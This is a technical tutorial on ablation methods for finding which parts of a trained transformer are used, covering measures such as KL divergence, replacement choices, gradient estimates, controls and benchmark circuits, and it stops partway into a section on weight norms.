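# How to find which parts of a trained transformer are used

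## Parts of a transformer and what it means to use one

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of them, until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Deleting some parts of a trained transformer barely changes its predictions, while deleting others ruins them, and the size of a part's weights is a poor guide to how much deleting it will change the predictions.

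Engineers look for unused parts to remove so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its answers, want to know which parts to examine. Both groups use *ablation*: they replace a part's output with something uninformative, such as zero, then run the model again and compare the results. A *component* is any part that one can alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP, a whole layer, a single weight, or a direction in a matrix or in the space of the model's internal vectors.

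### The residual stream and the blocks that add to it

The model begins with a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, which is one column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position to which everything later in the model adds. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and the layer has $H$ attention heads, then

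$$y^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}\big(N(x^{\ell})\big), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = y^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}\big(N(y^{\ell})\big).$$

$N$ is a normalization step. Its most common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. $N$ changes only the copy of the stream that enters a block, not the stream itself.

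Both equations only add to the stream, so after the last layer it is the sum of the embedding, every head's output and every MLP's output. A final normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn that sum into one score per vocabulary token, the logits. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the main source of this view, describes the stream as a communication channel that each block reads from through one linear map and writes to through another.

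Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Writing $n_i$ for the normalized stream at position $i$, a head's output there is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, n_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{n_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, n_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what it writes. Both are $d \times d$, but each is a product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. Many current models also rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their attention on an *attention sink*, usually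 the first token. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) observed in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that the vector a head takes from such a token tends to be very small.

An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalized stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to $d$ dimensions. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) describes Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, as having 60 layers of 32 heads and a stream 5,376 numbers wide. It therefore has 1,920 heads, which form 1,842,240 pairs.

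Because the residual stream is a sum, ablating a head to zero subtracts one term from it. The later terms also change, since every later component now reads an altered stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) works this out for the smallest case, a head and the MLP in the same layer, where removing the head changes the MLP's output even though the MLP itself is not edited. Over 39 ablations in small transformers, the more the MLP's output changed, the worse subtracting only the head's term predicted the edited model (rank correlation −0.83).

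Code that removes a head by zeroing its slice of numbers must do so before the heads' results are combined. Software usually concatenates these results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which adds up their contributions. Each head has its own slice only before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a slice after it, when the heads were already mixed. On GPT-2 small, the program's importance scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and its five top-ranked heads included none of the correct top five.

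Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream is special in principle. Some newer designs, called hyper-connections, keep several streams in parallel. With $n$ streams stacked as the rows of $X$, the update becomes $X^{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}} X^{\ell} + H_{\text{post}} F(H_{\text{pre}} X^{\ell})$, where $F$ is the block and the learned matrices $H_{\text{pre}}$, $H_{\text{post}}$ and $H_{\text{res}}$ respectively merge, spread and mix the streams. *xHC* (2026) reports that four streams are practical at large scale. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

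### Singular value decomposition and principal components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The matrix maps an input along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Each pair of directions is a *singular direction* of the matrix. Keeping only the $k$ terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the original in squared error.

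Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of vectors, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the previous ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the set's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

An SVD of the table of vectors gives the principal components if the table is centred first. Without centring, SVD and PCA can give completely different directions. Suppose a thousand points are scattered around (10, 0), with a spread of 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first principal component lies along the second axis, where the points vary most, but the top singular vector of the raw table lies along the first, because all the points are far from zero in that direction.

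Researchers usually apply SVD to weights and PCA to activations, the vectors that arise when the model runs on text. But Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the token embeddings, which are weights, and *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies SVD to the activations of attention heads. Checking which matrix was analyzed is useful because the results mean different things. The SVD of a weight matrix uses no text, so a large $\sigma_i$ means only that the matrix would amplify an input along $v_i$ if it received one. PCA of activations does reflect the text, but it doesn't show whether any later component reads the direction with the most variance.

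### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t).$$

Perplexity is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

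KL divergence compares two models and does not involve the true next token. If the original model gives probabilities $p$ and the altered model gives $q$, then at one position

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

and one averages over positions. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value, so an analyst should say which model came first.

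Searching for unused parts involves small KL values, which need to be calculated carefully. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with compressed versions of itself. Some of the layers compared had true divergences of about 0.00006 nats. Rounding the logits to a coarser 16-bit format before calculating the KL caused errors of 31% to 124% in the results for 8-bit compression. Calculating the KL from the logits in the precision the model produced them in avoids this rounding error.

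### Five things "used" can mean

Someone who reports that a model uses a component may be making any of these claims:

1. The component's weights are large.
2. Its output is large.
3. Removing it changes the predictions. The size of the change is the component's *effect*, and KL divergence is the usual measure.
4. Removing it raises the loss. The signed change in loss is its *helpfulness*, which is negative if the model does better without the component.
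5. Nothing else in the model can replace it.

Four invented cases show that a claim on the list can be true without the next one being true.

A head can have large weights and still produce a small output. For example, its OV matrix might multiply one input direction by 50 and every other direction by nearly zero, which gives the matrix a large norm. If only Korean text puts anything in that direction, the head writes almost nothing on English text.

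A component can have a large output and no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose the residual stream at some position holds +5 along a direction that no later matrix reads, and an MLP adds −10 along it, leaving −5. The stream's length has not changed, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before, and every later component receives the same input as it would have without the MLP.

A component can change a model's predictions without reducing its average loss. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. On half the positions, a component raises the probability of the correct token from 0.25 to 0.5, and on the other half it lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The average loss is 1.04 nats with or without the component, but the KL divergence between the models with and without it is 0.14 nats, because the component changes every prediction.

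This third gap is common in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes compressed models whose log-probabilities look like the original's plus symmetric noise. Such noise cancels in the average and leaves perplexity where it was, which is why the paper recommends reporting KL as well. KL has the opposite blind spot. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and wrote each version's benchmark score as

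$$\text{score} = \text{original score} + \frac{\text{vol}\,(2f-1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, vol the number of answers that switched between right and wrong, and $f$ the fraction of switches that were improvements. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL tracked a combined measure of vol almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94) and overall benchmark quality not at all (0.00). Across all 28 the correlation with quality was −0.72, so KL does catch serious damage. It just can't tell a small improvement from a small loss.

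Removing heads can even improve accuracy on a task, which shows that those heads affect the output but make it worse on that task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models of about three billion parameters each for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a given task, then checked the chosen sets on questions not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

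The last case is a component that is helpful but replaceable. Suppose head A gives the correct name a lead of 4 logits over its only rival, for a loss of 0.018 nats. Head B writes nothing while A is working, but supplies a lead of 3 logits when A is removed. Removing A raises the loss only to 0.049, compared with 0.693 when both are removed. A still passes the test for helpfulness, although B makes up for most of its absence. Removing B alone doesn't change the loss at all, so someone who tried only that might call B unused. A component can also be replaceable without any other component changing its behaviour. Khemais constructs examples in which several components push towards the same answer, and the model still gives that answer when any one of them is removed.

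### Used on which text, and by what measure

Each of these claims, except the one about weights, also depends on the inputs. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B (head 25 of layer 16) that attends to a sink on Wikipedia text. Removing it barely affects the model there but clearly hurts it on computer code from GitHub. Someone who tested only on Wikipedia would have concluded that the head could be removed.

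The choice of measure matters just as much. In one model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four particular heads in the first layer raised the ordinary loss from 1.706 to 1.823, and removing four others raised it to 1.802. The two sets are about equally important by that measure, but not on the experiment's probe task, where removing the first set cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151 and removing the second left it almost unchanged, at 0.847.

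The same benchmark can make different layers seem important, depending on how it is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they scored the models by the likelihood of the answer options, but deleting middle and late layers also hurt performance badly when the models had to write out their answers. Claims that a model's deep layers are dispensable often rest on likelihood scoring, so they deserve some suspicion.

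Accuracy is also a poor measure of an ablation's effect when it is near 0% or 100%. Huang's GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a copying task. No ablation can lower a score of 0%, and near 100% a model can become much less confident without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still changes in both cases.

### The order of work

An analysis starts with a claim that specifies the component, which of the five senses of "used" applies, the text, and the measure. For example, one can test whether setting head 25 of layer 16 to zero raises the loss on GitHub code, but showing what the head computes requires separate evidence. Quirke found heads in a Qwen model whose removal damaged clock arithmetic by 1.875 nats. Moving the leading head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem made the addition answer more likely by 1.209 nats,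 but an activation from another subtraction problem did so by 1.338 nats, so whatever the head carried was not specific to addition.

The next step is a quick screen, because nobody can test 1.8 million pairs of heads one by one. Norms of weights and outputs take little compute and can suggest candidates, though the invented cases show why they can't establish which parts are used. Nguyen and colleagues screened by ablating each head on its own, then kept the ten most promising and tested all 175 sets of one to three heads from those ten.

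The next step is to remove each candidate on text that the screen did not use, and compare the effect with that of removing other components of the same kind. This requires choosing what sort of uninformative content to put in the component's place, and how much. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which a component is fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same whether the component is removed wholly or in part, alone or together with other unimportant ones.

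A component that still looks unused after all these checks may be a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for this by removing the main component first, then measuring how much more effect removing the candidate has. In the invented example, removing head B has an effect of zero nats while head A is in place and 0.645 nats once A is gone.

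## Removing a part and measuring the damage

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the damage from ablating a component $A$ as

$$\text{damage} = \mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A(x) = a))\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $A(x)$ is the component's normal output, and $a$ is the replacement. The "do" means that the analyst sets only this component's output to $a$, and every later component recomputes as usual. The function diff can be any measure of difference, such as KL divergence or a change in log-probability.

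### The test from start to finish

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small is a good template because it includes every step of a proper test and ran in under four minutes without a GPU.

1. Choose the inputs. Huang generated 200 sequences of four words followed by the first three of them again, so that the correct continuation is the fourth word. Half of the sequences went into a held-out set before any measurement.
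2. Choose the measure, here the drop in the log-probability of the correct word.
3. Choose the replacement, here zero.
4. Run the model with each candidate removed. Huang ablated all 144 heads, one at a time, on the first half of the data and picked the five with the largest effects.
5. Compare with controls. On the held-out half, the five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats. Over 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029.
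6. Report an interval. Huang drew 2,000 new samples from the held-out examples, with replacement, and recalculated the average each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.353 to 0.474 nats. Statisticians call this procedure the bootstrap.

The figures in step 5 are average effects of removing single heads. Removing all five at once could do more damage than the sum of the individual effects.

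The last step is easy to neglect. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept a chosen set of components in a GPT-2-sized model, replaced everything else, and counted how often the model still predicted the same token. On 28 predictions the chosen set succeeded 54% of the time and a comparison set of equal size 32%. On 150 predictions the order reversed, with 60% for the chosen set and 65% for the other. A 95% interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ examples is roughly

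$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which near one half is ±19 percentage points for 28 examples and ±8 for 150. The interval for a difference between two proportions is wider still. If the two sets of 28 results were independent, it would be about ±25 points, enough to cover the whole 22-point lead.

### What to put in the component's place

Five replacements are common, and they answer different questions.

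| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if someone deletes the component and puts nothing in its place? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$ | Does it matter that the output varies from input to input? |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | What happens if the output reflects the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with one relevant fact changed | Does the component carry that fact? |
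| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do if this output never changes? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last one. Their constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A(x)=a))\big).$$

No formula gives $a^*$, so one has to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss stops falling. It minimizes the loss on the correct answers rather than the divergence from the original model, so the ablated model could end up better at the task than the original. In Li and Janson's version, which uses the divergence, the ablated model can't score better than the original because the original's divergence from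 itself is zero.

Counterfactual ablation is the only method in the table that leaves the component with information about the current input. A standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something to someone, and the model should name John. Here $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with other names. A head that tracks only grammar would behave almost identically on both sentences, so ablating it has little effect, and the test picks out heads that track names. However, someone has to invent suitable pairs for each task, and there may not be any for ordinary web text.

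Even computing the mean requires some decisions. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts separately at each token position, but pooled the late positions because only the longest prompts reach them, and an average over very few prompts would carry information about which prompt the model was reading. In zero ablation, they also left the first position unchanged. It holds the same padding token in every prompt, so it carries no information about the input, and it often serves as an attention sink.

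### A head that writes the same vector every time

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The difference is greatest for a head whose output never varies.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, each correct half the time. One head adds 3 to A's logit minus B's on every input. The rest of the model contributes −1 to this difference when A is correct and −5 when B is correct. The total is therefore +2 when A is correct and −2 when B is correct, so the model favours the correct answer every time, and its loss is 0.127 nats.

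Zero ablation replaces the head's constant output of 3 with 0. The model then prefers B even when A is correct, and its average loss rises to 0.660, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by guessing. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which is also 3, so nothing changes. Resample and optimal ablation don't change anything either.

The model depends on the constant vector this head adds, but that vector carries no information about the text. An engineer can therefore delete the head only by adding the vector somewhere else, for example as a fixed bias. An interpretability researcher tracing how information about the text reaches the output can ignore the head. Zero ablation tests whether the head can be deleted without a replacement, and mean ablation tests whether the researcher can ignore it.

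### How a replacement can exaggerate importance

Replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing gives later layers false information, which makes the component look more important than it is.

The paper illustrates this with a model that distinguishes two inputs using a single component. In a version with less extreme probabilities, the intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. If the model only lost the component's information, the sensible prediction would be 0.5 for each answer, a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original. But half of the time, resample ablation puts in the activation from the other input, and the model gives 0.99 to the wrong answer, a divergence of 4.50 nats. The other half of the time the output is unchanged, so the average damage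 is 2.25 nats, about three and a half times the damage from losing the information alone.

Zero and mean ablation can also go wrong by creating values that never occur in the model. For example, a head might write either +1 or −1 along some direction, equally often, while a later MLP responds strongly to values near 0. Training would not have prevented this response, because the MLP never received such values. Both zero and mean ablation replace the head's value with 0, so the MLP writes a large vector unlike any that the following layers received in training, and the predictions may get much worse. Resample ablation avoids this problem because it uses only values that the head produces, although it can still put a value into a context where that value never appears.

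Optimal ablation causes as little spoofing as any constant can. If the search finds the best constant, it also does no more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the damage from resampling is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. If the model's output depended linearly on the component and the damage were measured as squared error, the best constant would be the mean. Transformers are far from linear, so the best constant and the mean can differ a lot.

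The ablation methods differed a lot on indirect object identification (IOI). Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and found an average damage of 0.0584 nats with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's (rank correlation 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation).

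Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. That seems right for this task, but a low number isn't necessarily more accurate. The constant is fitted to the task, so if most of the answers are the same, it could supply that answer itself. They concede that it may also activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. And a near-zero result means only that a constant can replace the component, which is why the head that always adds 3 scores exactly zero.

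Another solution is to train the model with dropout, which switches off random components so that later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Zero ablation is then a fair test. But Li and Janson point out that such training also rewards the model for spreading each computation over many components, so it changes what one wanted to study.

### How much the choice matters in practice

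*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes another constant to replace activations with. It reports that some individual entries of a head's output cluster around a value other than zero, and sometimes around two values, so the mean falls where there are few real activations. Its method, *peak ablation*, uses the most common value instead, found by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one.

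They then ablated a random half of these entries in four models. Mistral 7B, which normally predicts 60.1% of next tokens correctly, scored 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. The order was the same in OPT 1.3B, but the gap between peak and zero was about as large as the variation between random choices of entries. In an image model, the three constants gave indistinguishable results. When they ablated 90% of the entries in RoBERTa, zeros did better than peaks (11.2% against 6.4%). Resampling was much worse in the two next-token models, at 18% to 30%. But the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so this is little evidence about resampling from ordinary text.

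More recent papers mostly find that zero and mean ablation agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, and the first layer's MLP ranked first under zero, mean and swap ablation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations. The KL divergence from setting weights to the average of the whole matrix differed from that of setting them to zero by a median of about 2%. The gap was about 55% when weights were set to the average of their column instead.

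*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why zero and mean ablation usually agree. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The average activation in these models is about 0.0001 or less, so both methods replaced activations with nearly the same value. GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero, and its correlation was only 0.541. Li and Janson also used GPT-2 for their comparison of single components, so the gap between zero and mean ablation may be smaller in other models than their figures suggest.

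This agreement mostly concerns components with large effects. Finding unused parts depends on small effects, where a constant like the 3 in the example can account for the whole result. It makes sense to run both methods on a component before calling it unused.

The choice of replacement also matters much more when one keeps a few components and replaces everything else. Removing the components that Oskin had identified as important for a prediction changed that prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. The higher figure for zeros is misleading, because much of what a model writes makes the token it ends up predicting less likely, and zeroing the rest of the model removes that effect too.

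### Estimating the damage from gradients

Ablating components one at a time takes a run of the model for each. That is fine for 144 heads but hopeless for billions of weights. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Treat the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as a function of the component's output $a$ and expand it around the actual value:

$$\mathcal{L}(a') = \mathcal{L}(a) + \nabla_a \mathcal{L}\cdot(a'-a) + \tfrac12 (a'-a)^{\top} H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

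$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the linear term and setting $a' = 0$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx -\nabla_a\mathcal{L}\cdot a.$$

This is *Taylor importance*, which engineers use to choose parts to prune. For a single weight $w$ it becomes $-w\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$. Some versions take the absolute value or the square, which loses the sign.

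*Attribution patching* uses the same approximation for an activation from another input. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for a common set-up, in which the model reads a corrupted prompt and the analyst restores one activation from the clean prompt:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\big(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}\big).$$

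Here $f$ is a single number, usually the difference between two logits. Two forward passes and one backward pass give all the values the formula needs for every component in the model.

The linear estimate can measure helpfulness, the signed change in loss, but not KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the model is unaltered, so its gradient there is zero and the linear estimate is zero for every component. Estimating it requires the second-order term, whose matrix is built from the Fisher information.

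A more serious problem is that a gradient describes only small changes, and an ablation can be a large one. For example, if a head's scores for two tokens are 10 and 0, the softmax gives the first token a weight of $A = 0.99995$, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is $A(1-A)$, or 0.000045. If removing an earlier component lowers the first token's score from 10 to −10, the linear estimate is that its weight falls by 0.0009. The weight actually falls by 0.9999 and the head switches to the other token, so the estimate is about 1,100 times too small. The estimate fails because the softmax is *saturated*, meaning that it's so close to its limit that the slope is almost zero.

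Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope over points on the straight line between the two activations. In the example, using five evenly spaced scores from 10 to −10 gives an estimated fall of 1.32, still inaccurate but roughly the right size. The softmax that produces the final probabilities can also saturate. Measuring a difference in logits avoids this, but the softmaxes inside the attention heads can still saturate.

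Many researchers suspected layer normalization of causing much of the error. Making the residual stream longer without changing its direction has no effect on the normalized vector, so gradients vanish along that direction. Baroni and colleagues tested this by gradually fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor in place of the usual one, which depends on the vector. They then compared attribution patching with real patching on 480 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. It did help a simpler estimate, which multiplies each head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct contribution to the logits. The average error of that estimate fell from 49% to zero. The main errors in attribution patching must therefore come from elsewhere. Attention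 softmaxes and MLPs are the obvious candidates, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

Different gradient methods also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the heads and MLPs of five models with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that follows special rules for passing credit back through the layers. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The components that the two methods chose for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those that integrated gradients chose for two different tasks (0.56). The accuracy of gradient methods also depends on what replaces the activation. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that predicted the result of swapping activations well did much worse with zero ablation. One possible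 reason is that zero is often further from the real activation than another input's activation is.

In a search for unused parts, the worst error is a low score for a component that matters, and saturation causes this error. Gradient scores help decide what to test first, but a low score isn't enough to justify deleting a component.

### Controls

Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so the effect of removing selected components needs a baseline, usually the effect of removing the same number of random components of the same kind. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the drop of about 40% for the selected heads is clearly not a generic effect of removing heads. The evidence is weaker in the study of grammatical agreement, where mean ablation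 lowered performance by 7.88% for the selected 1% of units and by 5.82% for random units.

Li and Subramani build the control into their score:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without chosen components}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 20% without the chosen components and 65% without random ones, the necessity is 0.5. The random set has to contain the same mix of heads and MLPs as the chosen set. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a chosen set. An unmatched random set would therefore be almost all heads, and the comparison would mostly show that whole MLPs matter more than single heads.

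Control sets sometimes also need to match the selected set layer by layer. Four of the five heads that Huang selected were in the first two layers, where removing a head might disturb every later layer. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 control sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads. Their average effect was 0.051 nats, still far below the selected set's 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ control sets have at least as large an effect as the selected set, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. None of the 1,000 did, so the p-value is about 0.001.

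Neither control shows that the heads matter for copying in particular. To test that, Huang measured how much removing the heads hurt copying and subtracted how much it hurt arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats, with a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. In a larger run with 500 examples, planned in advance, the difference was 0.056 nats and the p-value was 0.274. Li and Subramani found the same problem on a larger scale. When they used integrated gradients to choose heads and MLPs for each task, removing the ones chosen for a task hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the ones chosen for other tasks.

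Held-out data protects against a different mistake, which is treating random error as a real effect. Suppose none of 144 heads had any effect and each measurement contained independent random error. The largest measured effect would be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, just because it is the largest of 144. Measuring that head again on the same examples would repeat the error, but new examples would usually reveal it. In Huang's case the ranking was very consistent, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves.

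A random-weight control shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and how much from training. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, did this after grouping GPT-2 small's heads by how strongly their activity rises and falls together. They compared the groups with seven roles that earlier researchers had assigned to 26 heads in the IOI task. One measure checks whether heads with the same role land in the same group. On this measure, the trained model scored 0.81 to 0.85 and the random network scored 0.70. A stricter measure, which also rewards keeping different roles apart, gave 0.37 to 0.41 for the trained model and 0.05 for the random one, so training accounts for much of the structure.

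Their method involves no ablation, but the same control works for ablation results. For example, if removing early layers does more damage than removing late ones, repeating the test on a random network would show whether the pattern exists before training. The test would then have to measure damage with KL divergence or something similar, because an untrained model's accuracy is already at chance.

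### Models with known answers

When two methods disagree about a trained model, there is no known answer to check them against. Some researchers therefore build transformers whose workings they know in advance. Lindner and colleagues' 2023 compiler, Tracr, translates a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into transformer weights. Its user knows which head or MLP carries out each step, and can check whether a method finds exactly those components.

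However, compiled models are an easy test because most of their weights are exactly zero. One could find the unused parts just by looking at the weights, which doesn't work in an ordinary trained model.

InterpBench, a collection of models that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is more realistic because its models learn their weights by gradient descent. Training repeatedly swaps a component's activations between two inputs. The model is trained to produce the output that the program would give after the same swap if the component belongs to the intended circuit, and to keep its output unchanged if it doesn't. The models therefore have a known circuit without the zeros that would give it away. But because training controls only what happens under swaps, a component outside the circuit could still write a constant vector that the model needs. Zero ablation would then damage the model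 even though the benchmark labels that component unused. A benchmark like this can't settle whether zero or resample ablation is the better test, because it defines "unused" by resample ablation.

Circuits that researchers have traced by hand in real models provide a less exact standard for testing ablation methods. Li and Janson used two in GPT-2 small, one for IOI and one for a task about which years can follow a given year. They searched automatically for circuits that preserve the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits smaller than the hand-traced ones with 70% to 85% less damage, which would suggest that the researchers had missed most of the mechanism. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% less damage. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods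 exaggerate damage. Their argument depends on the hand-traced circuits being nearly right, but the evidence for those circuits comes largely from the same kind of patching experiments that are being tested.

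## What the size of a weight tells and does not tell

Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 changes both norms but not the model's output, because attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Ranking heads by the norms of their query matrices could therefore give different results for two models that compute the same function.

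### Changing the weights without changing the output

The factor of 10 is one case of a general rule. For any invertible $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $S$,

$$(S W_Q)^{\top}(S^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad (W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V.$$

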